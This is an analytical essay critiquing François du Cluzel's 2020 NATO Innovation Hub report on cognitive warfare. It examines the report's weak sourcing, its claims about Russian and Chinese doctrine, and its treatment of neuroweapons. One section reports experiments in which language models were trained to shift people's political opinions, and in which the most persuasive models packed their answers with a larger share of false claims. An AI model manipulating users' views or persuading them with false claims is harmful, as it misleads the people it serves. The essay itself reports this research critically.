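# François du Cluzel's 2020 report "Cognitive Warfare" for NATO's Innovation Hub

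## Who commissioned the report and what it was built from

*Cognitive Warfare* is a 45-page study that François du Cluzel (2020) wrote between June and November 2020 for the Innovation Hub, an office of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) that gathers ideas from outside experts. Du Cluzel managed the Hub. He used the term cognitive warfare for conflict that targets how people think and decide, and distinguished it from information warfare, an older concept whose aim, in his account, is to control the flow of information. He also argued that brain science was becoming a weapon and that NATO should recognise the Human Domain as a sixth operational domain, in addition to the five in which it formally plans and conducts operations (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace).

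Du Cluzel assembled the report from essays, student papers, books and web pages, and did no surveys or laboratory work for it. Its credibility therefore depends a good deal on who commissioned it and where its text came from.

### The Hub and its commission

The Innovation Hub belongs to Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's future concepts and capabilities. ACT says it began in 2003. It is led by the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT). According to NITECH, a NATO technology magazine, Serge Da Deppo founded the Hub.

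Du Cluzel described the Innovation Hub in *How NATO is Innovating Toward the Future*, a 2020 interview with The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet. The Hub is on the campus of Old Dominion University, outside NATO's premises, so that people with no defence experience can deal with it easily. Since 2013 it has taken questions that matter to Allied Command Transformation (ACT), put them in a generic and unclassified form to a worldwide network, and worked through the answers with ACT's specialists. By May 2020 the network had 3,000 members from more than 70 nations. In 2019 the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation enlarged the Hub into an Innovation Branch with a laboratory side, and du Cluzel called the result both a think tank and a lab.

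Part of the Hub's job was to disagree with headquarters. In 2015 ACT asked the Hub for an alternative to its regular Strategic Foresight Analysis, with more challenging ideas. The Hub delivered one in under six months at no extra cost, and du Cluzel said it greatly impressed the chain of command. In 2020 ACT was drafting the Warfighting Capstone Concept, a long-range vision for the alliance's armed forces that NATO (2021) described as its "Military North Star" towards 2040, and SACT asked the Hub for what du Cluzel called a "disruptive alternate study" to accompany it. The Hub had to describe warfare 20 years ahead, work out what military means NATO would need and what effects they should have, and say where to start in the short term. It interviewed experts, ran an online crowdsourcing exercise with the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command and a Californian university, and collected essays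 from prominent authors. It handed in the study at the end of March. Du Cluzel could not share the text with the interviewer because it was classified, but the Hub was publishing the essays one by one.

That classified study is probably the "Warfighting 2040 Paper" that du Cluzel cites in the first sentence of *Cognitive Warfare* to support his claim that the nature of warfare has changed. The study's 20-year horizon fits the title, and an endnote labels one of the published essays "Innovation Hub Warfighting Study". But du Cluzel never says that the paper and the study are the same, and the Capstone Concept also looks ahead to 2040, so he may have meant an ACT draft. If he did mean the classified study, *Cognitive Warfare* opens by citing an earlier paper from his own office that outsiders cannot read.

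### Three questions, two versions and a disclaimer

Du Cluzel lists three "questions" in his introduction, though the first two are goals. He wants to raise awareness of cognitive warfare, including the risks and opportunities of new technologies that act on the mind, and to offer "out-of-the-box" insight. The third is whether "to recommend, or not," the human mind as an operational domain, on which he wants to give SACT strategic arguments.

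The Hub posted the study in two versions. One has November 2020 in its footers and the other, du Cluzel (2021), has January 2021. Both have "June-November 2020" on the cover, and the three questions are the same in both. The January version is a light copy-edit. It removes a leftover template prompt ("Type to enter text") from the cover, changes the note numbers to Roman numerals, smooths some sentences and adds at least one new typing error. The endnotes have the same content in both versions, including a Wikipedia address with half its title missing. The file with the January footers has the earlier date in its name (13 January, against 22 January for the other), so it is hard to say which version the Hub regarded as final.

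The disclaimer on page 3 is also identical. ACT sponsored the study, but the views in it "strictly reflect the discussions held on the Innovation Hub forums". They are not the views of ACT or the member nations, and nobody may quote them as an official statement. Citing *Cognitive Warfare* as NATO policy therefore contradicts its own disclaimer. But the report is more than a private essay, since a NATO command sponsored it and du Cluzel addressed its arguments to that command's head.

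### The bibliography and the endnotes

The bibliography is one page long, and almost every entry dates from September or October 2020. August Cole, an American writer of fiction about future wars, and Hervé Le Guyader, of a Bordeaux engineering school for applied cognitive science, wrote one of its two essays, on "NATO's 6th domain". James Giordano, a neuroscientist and ethicist then at Georgetown University, wrote the other, on the risks that neuroscience poses to NATO. Nicolas Israël and Sébastien-Yves Laurent contributed an article on jihadist violence. Eight contributors from Johns Hopkins University, working under a professor there, supplied two papers, one on "cognitive biotechnology" and one on cognitive warfare as "an attack on truth and thoughts". The last two entries are events: a disinformation experiment that a researcher at Old Dominion University directed on 7 October 2020,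 and a hackathon called "Hacking the Mind" that a Czech defence innovation hub ran the same month.

Little of this seemingly broad source material appears in the text. None of du Cluzel's 61 endnotes cites the student papers, the disinformation experiment or the hackathon. He reports no results from the experiment or the hackathon, and he doesn't say what the experiment tested.

Twelve of the endnotes cite work from the Hub's own circle. Another dozen cite books, mostly for a general audience, and only two of those give a page number. Three cite Wikipedia, for the meaning of "sockpuppet" (a false online identity), for behavioural economics and for a count of more than 180 cognitive biases. Du Cluzel's central distinction, that the attacker targets how people think rather than what they think, rests on a post by Zac Rogers on a US Army blog. For what he calls a Princeton University study of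 video gamers, he links to a 2017 web article on whether video games are really mindless. He also quotes a 2008 report of the US National Research Council, but the endnote reads "Ibid." and so refers to a different report, from 2014.

Some of the sourcing is better than this. Du Cluzel uses specialist analysts and an article by Chinese military doctors for Chinese military thinking, and a Canadian defence research paper for Russian methods. A think-piece also does not need the detailed referencing of a journal article. But the notes are so loose that a numbered note is not enough reason to trust a claim.

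### Sentences from a work of fiction

One of the essays from the spring 2020 study is, according to its own disclaimer, "a work of fiction". Le Guyader's *Weaponization of neurosciences*, from February 2020, tells the story of NATO's struggle against "mind hacking" from 2018 to 2040. It opens with an excerpt from an imagined declaration by NATO's leaders at a Brussels summit in July 2026, which recognises the human mind as a domain of operations. It ends with the alliance invoking Article 5, its mutual defence clause, after a skirmish with gene-edited Chinese soldiers in Zambia and a bioweapon attack that kills Sámi reindeer herders in Norway.

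In the invented declaration, the leaders justify their decision by citing NBIC (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science), which Le Guyader treats as converging fields. They declare that hybrid attacks drawing on NBIC are an unprecedented threat because they target "the most vital infrastructure we rely on: the human mind". Du Cluzel's conclusion contains nearly the same sentence, with "everyone relies on" in place of "we rely on". Both texts use the phrase "NBIC-fueled hybrid attacks" and make the same error in English, "inasmuch they target".

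Du Cluzel credits the sentence in endnote 59, which gives Le Guyader's name, the title and the month. But he puts no quotation marks around the words, and he labels the source a "Warfighting Study" without saying that it is fiction. He also kept the word "today", which is a problem because Le Guyader's leaders are speaking in 2026, after several years of fictional reports, scandals and diplomacy have persuaded them of the threat. In du Cluzel's report, "today" means November 2020, when none of that had happened, and he offers nothing in its place.

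Du Cluzel gives no credit for a second borrowing, which comes from Le Guyader. He begins his passage on Russian doctrine with the words "In 2012, Vladimir Karyakin added", although he has quoted nobody before Karyakin. Le Guyader first quotes a Russian major-general, Vladimir Belous, writing in 2009 about how to manipulate an adversary's population, and then introduces Karyakin with the same words. Du Cluzel copied the Karyakin quotation and its lead-in but left out the Belous quotation. His version also keeps a doubled "also" from Le Guyader's, but his note cites only Karyakin's article in a Moscow newspaper.

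The two endnotes after number 59 both read "Ibid.", so they also refer to Le Guyader's fictional essay. One is cited for a quotation about the human domain as a "disruptive innovation", the other for a whole annex on Russia's National Technology Initiative. Neither the quotation nor the initiative appears in the essay. Most likely somebody moved a note, which left these references pointing to the wrong source, and nobody caught the error before the January version.

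How much should a reader hold against du Cluzel here? Less than the word "fiction" might suggest, I would not say nothing.

Le Guyader used the story to make a serious argument. He wrote that a little dramatisation did not stop him from voicing his "deep beliefs", and he ended with real recommendations, including a ten-month survey of the mind-hacking threat, starting in April 2020, that the Hub might coordinate. The Hub works by pooling contributors' text, and the disclaimer presents the study as a record of discussion, so the borrowing does not prove bad faith or make the claim about NBIC false. But the sentence is one contributor's opinion, given without evidence where most readers would expect a finding.

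### The Watts definition and the brain-science chapter

The origin of du Cluzel's definition of cognitive warfare is harder to settle. He credits it to Clint Watts, a former FBI agent who writes about online propaganda, and cites Watts's 2018 book *Messing with the Enemy* without giving a page number. The definition says that cognitive warfare "opposes the capacities to know and to produce" and "actively thwarts knowledge", which is strange English and reads like a translation. The next paragraph of du Cluzel's report strengthens that impression. It gives a second, slightly different version of the definition, then repeats word for word a sentence about what the cognitive sciences cover, as if two drafts of one translation had stayed in the text.

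A French text is the obvious candidate for the source. French writers were using *guerre cognitive* well before 2018, at first for economic rivalry in which competitors fight over knowledge and use it as a weapon. The subtitle of Harbulot and Lucas's collection *La guerre cognitive* (2002) means "the weapon of knowledge". Du Cluzel's definition, "the way of using knowledge for a conflicting purpose", fits that tradition much better than it fits Watts's book about trolls and hackers. So does his remark that the practice spread to political, economic and cultural life from the early 1990s. The credit to Watts is therefore doubtful, though the resemblance does not prove which French text du Cluzel used.

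The point also affects the meaning, because the French *opposer* can mean to pit one thing against another. The original may therefore have described a contest between two sides' abilities to produce knowledge. In du Cluzel's second version, cognitive warfare "degrades" the capacity to know, which is an attack on the mind. He had clearer definitions available. The Johns Hopkins group defined it as "the weaponization of public opinion by external entities", as quoted in Cliffipedia's *Cognitive warfare* (a copy of the Wikipedia article).

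Giordano's writing appears to have shaped much of the chapter on brain science. Its abbreviation for neuroscience and technology, "NeuroS/T", is in the title of Giordano's October 2020 essay, and three of the chapter's notes credit work that he wrote or co-wrote. The prose also shifts from du Cluzel's short declarations to the long, qualified sentences of an American academic. But du Cluzel does not mark which words are Giordano's, and three notes don't show how closely he followed Giordano's work. In the preceding chapter, du Cluzel also quotes Giordano's claim that the brain will be the battlefield of the 21st century, so that quotation and the brain science chapter are probably not independent sources.

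SACT wanted advice on one question, which was whether NATO should add a new domain. Le Guyader had already argued in February 2020 that the human mind should be NATO's next domain. In September, he and Cole argued for a broader "human domain" in an essay that du Cluzel cites in five notes. Du Cluzel recommended the Human Domain in November and set out no case against a new domain, although his brief had included the words "or not".

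## The claim that the human mind is a new battlefield

Du Cluzel's central claim was that adversaries can now attack the way whole populations think, and that Western societies could "lose the next war without a fight" if they fail to respond.

### The argument at full strength

Du Cluzel starts by contrasting control over the flow of information with attacks on the way people think. He writes that militaries designed information warfare mainly to support physical attacks on the battlefield. An army that jams its enemy's radios before an assault is doing information warfare. In cognitive warfare the radios can keep working, because the attacker targets the listeners' ability to judge what they hear. Cognitive warfare also has a larger aim, since militaries did not design information warfare to achieve lasting political success.

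The attacker has to know the audience well, and open societies make that easy. People publish details of their lives, companies collect data on behaviour to sell advertising, and anyone who obtains the data can use it for other purposes. Du Cluzel compares the method to social engineering, in which hackers study a target at length before talking them into compliance. Even public scholarship helps, because a country's historians and political scientists show outsiders where its people are divided.

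The attacker wants to destroy trust in elections, institutions, politicians and allies. This is easier and cheaper than attacking power grids or factories, and victims struggle to prove who did it. Du Cluzel thinks NATO is especially exposed. He quotes Cole and Le Guyader, who wrote that the alliance rests on "invisible contracts" of shared values between nations that fought each other for centuries. They added that adversaries carefully study the scars those wars left.

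The victims of propaganda also do much to spread it. Du Cluzel takes the term "participatory propaganda" from a 2017 paper by Alicia Wanless and Michael Berk on how audiences help to spread persuasive messages. People now share a story, comment on it and add their own version, whereas in the older model they listened to what a state broadcast. They mostly don't know whom they are helping, and their friends receive the story from somebody they trust.

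Du Cluzel calls cognitive warfare "potentially endless" because nobody can surrender or sign a peace treaty to end it. It can accompany a military campaign or go on without one. The harm builds up slowly, so there may never be a single act serious enough to justify a military response.

The argument explains why a state that cannot beat NATO in battle might prefer this kind of attack, and why more tanks would not help against it. But the opening contrast between cognitive and information warfare is weaker than it looks. Du Cluzel describes information operations by quoting Stuart Green, a former US Navy commander, who lists five core capabilities. Two of these, psychological operations and military deception, target people's thinking. Green also calls information operations the closest American equivalent to cognitive warfare. Du Cluzel clearly distinguishes the two only by reducing information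 warfare, a sentence later, to control over the flow of information.

### Russian reflexive control

Du Cluzel uses the Russian theory of reflexive control to show that adversaries already fight this way. Thomas (2004) gives the usual definition, in which one side conveys "specially prepared information" to an opponent so that he voluntarily makes the decision the sender wants. The sender works out how the opponent reasons and what he would have to believe to choose wrongly, then supplies true or false evidence for that belief.

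*Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine war* (De Kievit, 2023) credits the mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre with coining the term "reflexive control" in 1965. Soviet officers developed the theory for military use, and in 1997 Colonel Sergei Komov listed eleven mechanisms. In "pacification", for example, an army presents its preparations for an attack as a routine exercise. "Distraction" means threatening a vital location so that the opponent doubts his plan, and "overload" means sending him a large amount of conflicting data.

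Du Cluzel's summary of the theory agrees with this. He says the information must suit the target's logic, culture, psychology and emotions, and that the target should feel the decision was his own. He cites *Russian reflexive control*, a study that Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) wrote for Canada's defence research agency. The study examines when the method had worked, how to counter it, and how the Canadian forces might use it.

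Du Cluzel's claim that Russian cognitive warfare "falls under" reflexive control is a problem because reflexive control requires an opponent who reasons predictably. A general who can no longer think clearly is hard to steer towards a particular decision. Reflexive control also works by feeding the opponent information, which sounds more like information warfare as du Cluzel distinguishes it from cognitive warfare. Overload is a partial exception because it does impair judgement, but the slow destruction of public trust is a different aim. The NATO Defense College's handbook on Russian methods (2016) covers "Subversion and Destabilisation" separately from reflexive control, and that category suits du Cluzel's argument much better.

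Du Cluzel adds that Russia has since broadened the theory into "Perception Management". Kamphuis (2018) reports that Keir Giles, a co-author of the Canadian study, thinks this phrase has partly replaced the older one in Russian sources and that Russians seem to have taken it directly from Western literature. Du Cluzel does not mention a Western origin.

Du Cluzel's only evidence that the method works is a one-sentence claim, without a footnote, that Russia "gained a strategic advantage" in Ukraine before the physical conflict. In 2020 he could point to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014 with almost no bloodshed. The full invasion of February 2022 was a harder test. De Kievit describes how Russian state media spent 2021 portraying President Volodymyr Zelensky as a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet who planned a genocide of Russian speakers. In July 2021 Vladimir Putin published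 an essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians. In January 2022 hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites with a warning to "be afraid", and in the last days before the invasion separatists circulated faked footage of Ukrainian attacks.

None of this produced the welcome that Moscow wanted. Civilians around Kherson and Mykolaiv, in the largely Russian-speaking south, dug trenches and tracked Russian troop movements, and so many people volunteered for the army that it ran short of weapons for them. De Kievit thinks the Russians did better against Ukraine's commanders, who expected a smaller attack in the Donbas region because of repeated exercises near the border. If he is right, reflexive control misled generals about a military plan but did not change how a nation thought, which is the effect du Cluzel's argument depends on.

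### Chinese cognitive domain operations

Du Cluzel says that China has "an even broader definition" of cognitive warfare, which also draws on brain science and biotechnology. His main source for the concept is *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019), an article on how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, think about influence. The stated goal is "mind superiority", the ability to shape or even control an enemy's thinking and decisions in war and peacetime.

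Zeng Huafeng, a leading PLA theorist, proposed four ways to gain control over an adversary's thinking: manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting a people off from its historical memory so that it becomes open to new values, changing the ideology of its elites, and dismantling the symbols of its national identity. Du Cluzel doesn't mention this work, though it would have been the best support for his claim that an attacker can target how people think.

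Du Cluzel changes the meaning of what he takes from Beauchamp-Mustafaga's article. He writes that China "has defined" the cognitive domain as the battlefield for "ideological penetration" and for destroying troop morale. In the article, the words come from researchers at a Chinese military university, who wrote in August 2018 that such operations had become "the main battlefield for other countries". They also wrote that both sides in a war fight over morale. By leaving out "other countries", du Cluzel presents a Chinese complaint about foreign powers as a Chinese plan of attack.

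The missing words matter because fear of the United States recurs throughout the history of the concept. Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces the "cognitive domain" to a 2001 US Department of Defense report. PLA writers were using the term by 2005, at first to discuss how commanders make decisions in wartime. From about 2013 they worried that Washington was using social media to undermine Communist rule, as they believed it had done to other governments during the Arab Spring. They considered using the same methods against foreign populations only after that.

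Du Cluzel also makes Chinese thinking sound more settled than it was. He writes that Chinese strategists expect the pace and complexity of operations to increase "dramatically". His note credits Beauchamp-Mustafaga, but the passage follows Kania's *Minds at War* almost phrase by phrase, and Kania wrote "perhaps dramatically". She also calls the ideas of mental and cognitive dominance "nascent". Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that the PLA was "very likely in the early stages", partly because its terminology was inconsistent. Yet du Cluzel tells NATO that adversaries "have already integrated" this new space of competition.

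There was evidence for the threat. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found a 2018 article by engineers at Base 311, the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit, on the equipment needed for such operations on Facebook, Twitter and the messaging service LINE. A graduate student at a military institute had already explained how to imitate local speech on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board, so that readers would not notice a mainland author. Taiwan's government accused China of interfering in its November 2018 elections. But the Base 311 engineers complained that the PLA had done "little research" on the technology for mainstream social networks, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga left open how effective the campaigns would be. *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023) later reported that PLA researchers had come to see social media as a space for conflict in its own right.

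### Is it propaganda under a new name?

The obvious objection is that cognitive warfare is propaganda and psychological operations with a more scientific name. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, on whom du Cluzel relies for China, does not treat cognitive domain operations as a new type of war. He classifies them as psychological warfare, which the PLA counts as part of information operations.

Du Cluzel concedes that armies have "always" exploited the weaknesses of the human mind, but he argues that information now moves so fast, and reaches people in so many ways, that the mind can no longer process it. He adds that people who once received propaganda passively now help to make it.

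Speed and reach are real changes. The point about participation is weaker, because du Cluzel himself quotes an older definition of propaganda that already includes it. In 1962 the French sociologist Jacques Ellul described propaganda as a set of methods for bringing about the "active or passive participation" of a mass of people in a group's actions. Propagandists wanted active followers long before social media, but ordinary people did not own a printing press or a television station then. A follower can now reach thousands of strangers for free.

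A stronger defence, in Small Wars Journal's summary of du Cluzel's view, is that psychological warfare tries to change what people think, while cognitive warfare tries to shape how they reason. David Pappalardo, a French air force officer, develops the point in *Win the War Before the War?*, published in War on the Rocks. He accepts that deception is ancient. Bismarck shortened a royal telegram in 1870 to provoke France into war, and in 1943 the British fooled the Axis about the invasion of Sicily. But he argues that acting on information affects only the data that feeds thinking, whereas cognitive warfare acts on thinking itself. He calls the concept "more than just old wine in new bottles", though "not a revolution".

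Leaving aside drugs and devices that act on the brain, an attacker can reach a person's reasoning only through what that person sees and hears. Small Wars Journal itself defines cognitive war as the use of "targeted and tailored messages" and other nonviolent methods. Du Cluzel offers one mechanism, in which too much contradictory material makes every source less credible and leaves people wanting a firm answer, so they stop checking and fall back on their biases. This differs from ordinary persuasion because the attacker doesn't need anyone to believe a particular lie.

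The idea is plausible, and researchers could test it by measuring how well people weigh evidence before and after a campaign. Du Cluzel cites no such measurement. Without one, nobody can tell whether people are reasoning worse, have simply changed their minds, or distrust their government for good reasons.

The word "warfare" is also open to dispute. Strategists in the tradition of Carl von Clausewitz reserve it for conflicts in which both sides use organised violence or are ready to. Du Cluzel's cognitive war can take place without armed forces and may never end, which makes it hard to distinguish from hostile politics in peacetime. An older word, subversion, already covers attempts to turn a society against itself. If everyone who shares a misleading story is part of an attack, as du Cluzel's account implies, then calling it warfare turns ordinary political speech into a military problem.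 A democracy should require very good evidence before it accepts that.

The argument over definitions has continued since. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* contrasts "maximalist" and "minimalist" approaches, and *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (April 2026), from the CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, compares rival ways to understand the term.

### Cambridge Analytica

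Du Cluzel's main example of stolen data used as a weapon is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained personal data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He says the data showed the company what each person thought and "literally" gave it "a window into the minds of people". He gives no source for the phrase. The quotations near it come from Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism and from the company's former chief operating officer.

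The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the company for three years and reported her findings to Parliament in October 2020, a month before the date on du Cluzel's first version. Denham concluded that the company's methods were mostly well-known processes that used commonly available technology. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted whether their predictions were accurate and worried that the marketing promised more than the company could do. She also found that the company had not been involved in the Brexit referendum campaign, beyond some early enquiries.

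Research on political advertising gives more reason for doubt. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, using 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point, and the effect varied little with who saw it. If an advertisement works about equally well on everyone, there is little to gain from knowing each viewer's personality. Tappin and colleagues (2023) found more support for targeting, which clearly beat a single message for everyone on one of the two policy issues they tested. But matching messages to several personal traits worked no better than matching them to one.

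The case shows that a company could take personal data on a huge scale without consent, but not that it could read minds or change many votes. Du Cluzel's own report includes a more sober description of manipulation, in a boxed quotation from a 1997 text on "people hacking", which warns that social engineering is "not a way of mind control" and "far from foolproof".

### The Lancet study

Du Cluzel also gives an odder example, from the COVID-19 pandemic. He says a flood of texts on the disease overwhelmed people's ability to question what they read. He calls some of these texts "deliberately biased" and names "the Lancet study on chloroquine" as one of them. He gives no note for this either.

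The medical journal *The Lancet* published the study on 22 May 2020. It reported that hospital patients who took chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine, two malaria drugs, were more likely to die, and it claimed to draw on the records of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization paused its own hydroxychloroquine trial within days. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company run by one of the study's authors. After the company refused to give independent reviewers the full data, the other three authors withdrew the paper on 4 June.

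This was a scandal about unverifiable data and a failure of peer review. Nothing in it points to a hostile state or an attempt to weaken a society. It also counts against the mechanism that du Cluzel wanted it to illustrate, because people could still question what they read even when the volume of information was greatest. More than a hundred scientists signed an open letter questioning the numbers within a week, and the paper was retracted in under two. The affair did damage trust in science, so a loss of trust alone does not show that an attack took place.

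### The forecast about artificial intelligence

Citing a 2017 Atlantic Council paper by Matt Chessen, du Cluzel also predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon give propagandists "radically enhanced capabilities to manipulate human minds". Chinese officers hoped for similar capabilities. Beauchamp-Mustafaga mentions a June 2019 article in which Base 311 staff urged the PLA to replace fake online identities with software that would write posts and choose the best time to publish them.

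Large experiments have since tested part of this. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models changed opinions. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added much less. The most persuasive models worked by filling their answers with factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false than in less persuasive models' answers.

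In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential vote, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points.

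These results support du Cluzel's forecast that AI would make propaganda stronger, but they fit his explanation less well. He expected attackers to win by collecting data on individuals and exploiting their particular weaknesses, yet tailoring messages to individuals was among the less effective methods. The chatbots changed what people thought by supplying arguments and claims.

Persuasion is also easier in an experiment than in a campaign. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and nobody from the other side interrupted. A propagandist has to get people's attention and keep it despite rivals who may be using the same tools, and any change in opinion has to last until polling day. There is less evidence from actual operations. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a website with links to Russia that began using AI to write its articles.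 AI helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones.

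## The claim that brain science is becoming a weapon

Besides propaganda, du Cluzel warned of "neuro-weapons" that target the brain directly. He wrote that they were joining the older tools of information warfare and that NATO's adversaries were investing heavily in the technologies behind them.

### Four fields in name, mostly one in substance

Du Cluzel calls those technologies NBIC. The term goes back to *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored and Kluwer published in 2003. Its contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to merge, and hoped the combination would make people healthier and more capable. According to Le Guyader, forward-thinking scientists already took the convergence for granted, but the report caused a stir among political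 leaders who wanted an edge over their rivals.

Du Cluzel uses NBIC mainly as a label. The word "nanotechnology" appears only when he or someone he quotes spells out the abbreviation. He mentions biotechnology in passing, for example when he notes Russian interest in "genetic passports" that would steer soldiers with promising genes into particular jobs. Nearly all the other technical material is neuroscience. He could have found more on the other fields, since *Redefining Neuroweapons* (DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano 2020) had discussed gene editing and nanoparticles that carry substances into the brain in January 2020.

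Le Guyader had already joked about this problem. After the summit in his story, observers complain that NATO had rigorously studied only about "one and a half" of the four fields. It had looked at information technology and its possible effects on cognition, and had put off the rest. Du Cluzel's selection is different, but the complaint applies to him too. The label is so broad that progress in any of the four fields can pass for evidence of a threat to the mind.

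### Giordano's argument

The case for taking neuroweapons seriously comes largely from Giordano. He starts from "neuroS/T", which covers methods that assess the nervous system, such as brain scans, and methods that affect it, such as drugs. The two overlap, because a researcher who gives someone a drug to learn what part of the brain does also changes how that part behaves. Tools that doctors develop for patients can therefore have military uses, and an outsider may struggle to tell what a laboratory's work is for.

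"Cognitive Warfare" gives four premises. Armed forces and intelligence services already use neuroscience and technology (neuroS/T) and will use it more. It gives them considerable power. Many countries fund it, either for joint civilian and military purposes or directly for their armed forces. Countries could enter a "capabilities race" as each tries to counter or improve on the others' discoveries.

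This is ordinary arms-race reasoning, and it holds up fairly well because governments' fear that a rival is close to a working weapon is enough to start a race. So a race would not prove that the weapons work.

Du Cluzel lists three military uses of neuroscience. Armed forces can model the brain and connect it to machines, improve their own soldiers' performance and resilience, and use neuroscience directly against an enemy. He says the US Department of Defense has made perhaps the most energetic efforts, though he adds that many of its projects aim at medical treatment.

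Du Cluzel quotes a 2008 National Research Council report as saying that a better understanding of the brain "could be exploited" for military operations. According to DeFranco and colleagues, the report's committee thought neuroscience was not yet mature enough for operational use, a judgement du Cluzel leaves out. They say the committee changed its view in 2014 after advances in several areas. Du Cluzel does cite the 2014 report, but he says only that officials were considering such methods and "in some cases" evaluating them, not that they had fielded any.

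### Neurodata and the treaties

Giordano's other worry is "neurodata", large collections of information about people's brains. DeFranco and colleagues warn that somebody could alter the data to change how doctors or officials treat a person or group, or use it to design a way to harm a chosen target. The first needs little new science, since a hacker who can change one kind of medical record can probably change another. They give no example of the second.

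Du Cluzel says that hackers have already stolen biological data from universities, companies and health systems, and that neurodata is stored in the same places. His most detailed example is a Chinese company's database on more than two million people, including foreign politicians and military figures, but he doesn't say that it held any information about their brains.

He adds that the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons cover chemicals, toxins and biological agents but leave out neurotechnologies and "neuroinformatics". This is a fair point about devices and data. DeFranco and colleagues go further and argue that gene editing could let a state get around the biological convention with modified microbes. That is doubtful, because the convention bans hostile biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". Its weakness is enforcement, because it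 has no inspectors and, as DeFranco and colleagues point out, depends on governments acting in good faith.

A gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention has narrowed since du Cluzel's report. Some governments had read the convention as allowing police to use aerosols that act on the central nervous system. In December 2021, the parties to the convention voted that such use is not legitimate law enforcement.

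### The evidence on China and Russia

Du Cluzel writes that "China sees the brain" as the headquarters of the body, and that attacking a headquarters is one of the most effective ways to win. Eight pages later he writes that China "has defined" military brain science as a field that will create a new "brain war" style of combat. His notes for both statements name Li-Jun Hou, director of a military hospital, and cite the *Chinese Journal of Traumatology*, a medical journal, for May 2018. They almost certainly refer to the same article, which Hou wrote with two colleagues. The article expresses three authors' hopes for their own specialty, which do not amount to a national doctrine.

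A boxed quotation from He Fuchu, a senior Chinese military scientist who predicted that the human brain would "become a new combat space", carries more weight. His prediction is good evidence of interest near the top of the Chinese armed forces, though it is still a forecast.

Annex 1, titled "The weaponisation of neurosciences in China", does not describe a weapon. It covers how China recruits foreign scientists, uses patent law to its advantage, attracts patients from abroad and buys into academic publishing. It mentions deep brain stimulation for drug addiction and a proposed head transplant in Harbin. It also says China's rules on primate research are looser than Western ones, and that the director of the country's brain project hoped this would draw scientists from elsewhere.

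The title makes more sense in light of *Redefining Neuroweapons*, which distinguishes "hard" weapons that act on people's abilities from "soft" weapons that bring economic power in world markets. By that definition, a successful drug company counts as part of a country's arsenal. Dependence on medicines from China could be a strategic problem for NATO countries, but it is a trade problem and has no bearing on whether anyone can attack a brain.

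Annex 2 describes Russia's National Technology Initiative, a programme to make the country a leader in nine future high-tech markets by 2035. One of these, "NeuroNet", covers neuroscience and technology. The annex acknowledges Russia's weaknesses, including a fall of about 60 percent in research and development after the Soviet collapse. On weapons, it says that most of the details are classified and that Russian misinformation prevents an accurate assessment. That may be true, but it gives readers nothing to check and allows a lack of evidence to count as a sign of successful concealment.

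Better evidence was publicly available. British investigators had concluded that Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and in September 2020 German military scientists found a similar poison in the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Both were attacks on the nervous system with a chemical weapon, and recognising them as such did not require a new theory of war.

### What counts as a neuroweapon

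Du Cluzel's boldest claim on the subject is that "evidence now exists" of cognitive warfare tools that target military personnel directly, including a growing arsenal of neuroweapons. He cites no source and describes no incident. He is more careful in the executive summary, where he places neuroweapons among "future technological perspectives" and calls the mind one of "tomorrow's battlefields".

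The broad definition he uses helps to hide the problem. Under it, a weapon is "a means of contending against others", and a neuroweapon is one that works by improving or degrading the nervous system. That includes nerve gas, amphetamines, sedatives, sleep deprivation and the "distribution of emotionally provocative information", which covers even an upsetting post on social media.

There is some logic in grouping chemicals, brain-machine interfaces and propaganda together, since everything that changes behaviour does so through the nervous system. But du Cluzel's statement that neuroweapons have "demonstrated utility" in war is true of nerve gas and stimulants, which armies have used for generations, and a reader who has just read about brain-machine interfaces will probably apply it to those as well. The grouping also makes propaganda seem physically forceful and makes chemicals seem to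 reach as many people as propaganda does.

Le Guyader had defined neuroweapons more narrowly in a footnote, as weapons that specifically target the brain or central nervous system to change a person's mental state and behaviour "in a specific and predictable way". Nerve gas and most propaganda would not meet that definition. Du Cluzel cites Le Guyader's essay but does not use the definition.

### From one brain to a population

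Chemicals can do a great deal to a brain, but crudely. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. The gas overcame the militants, and more than 120 hostages died. The forces used it on a crowd in a closed building, and nobody could control the dose each person received.

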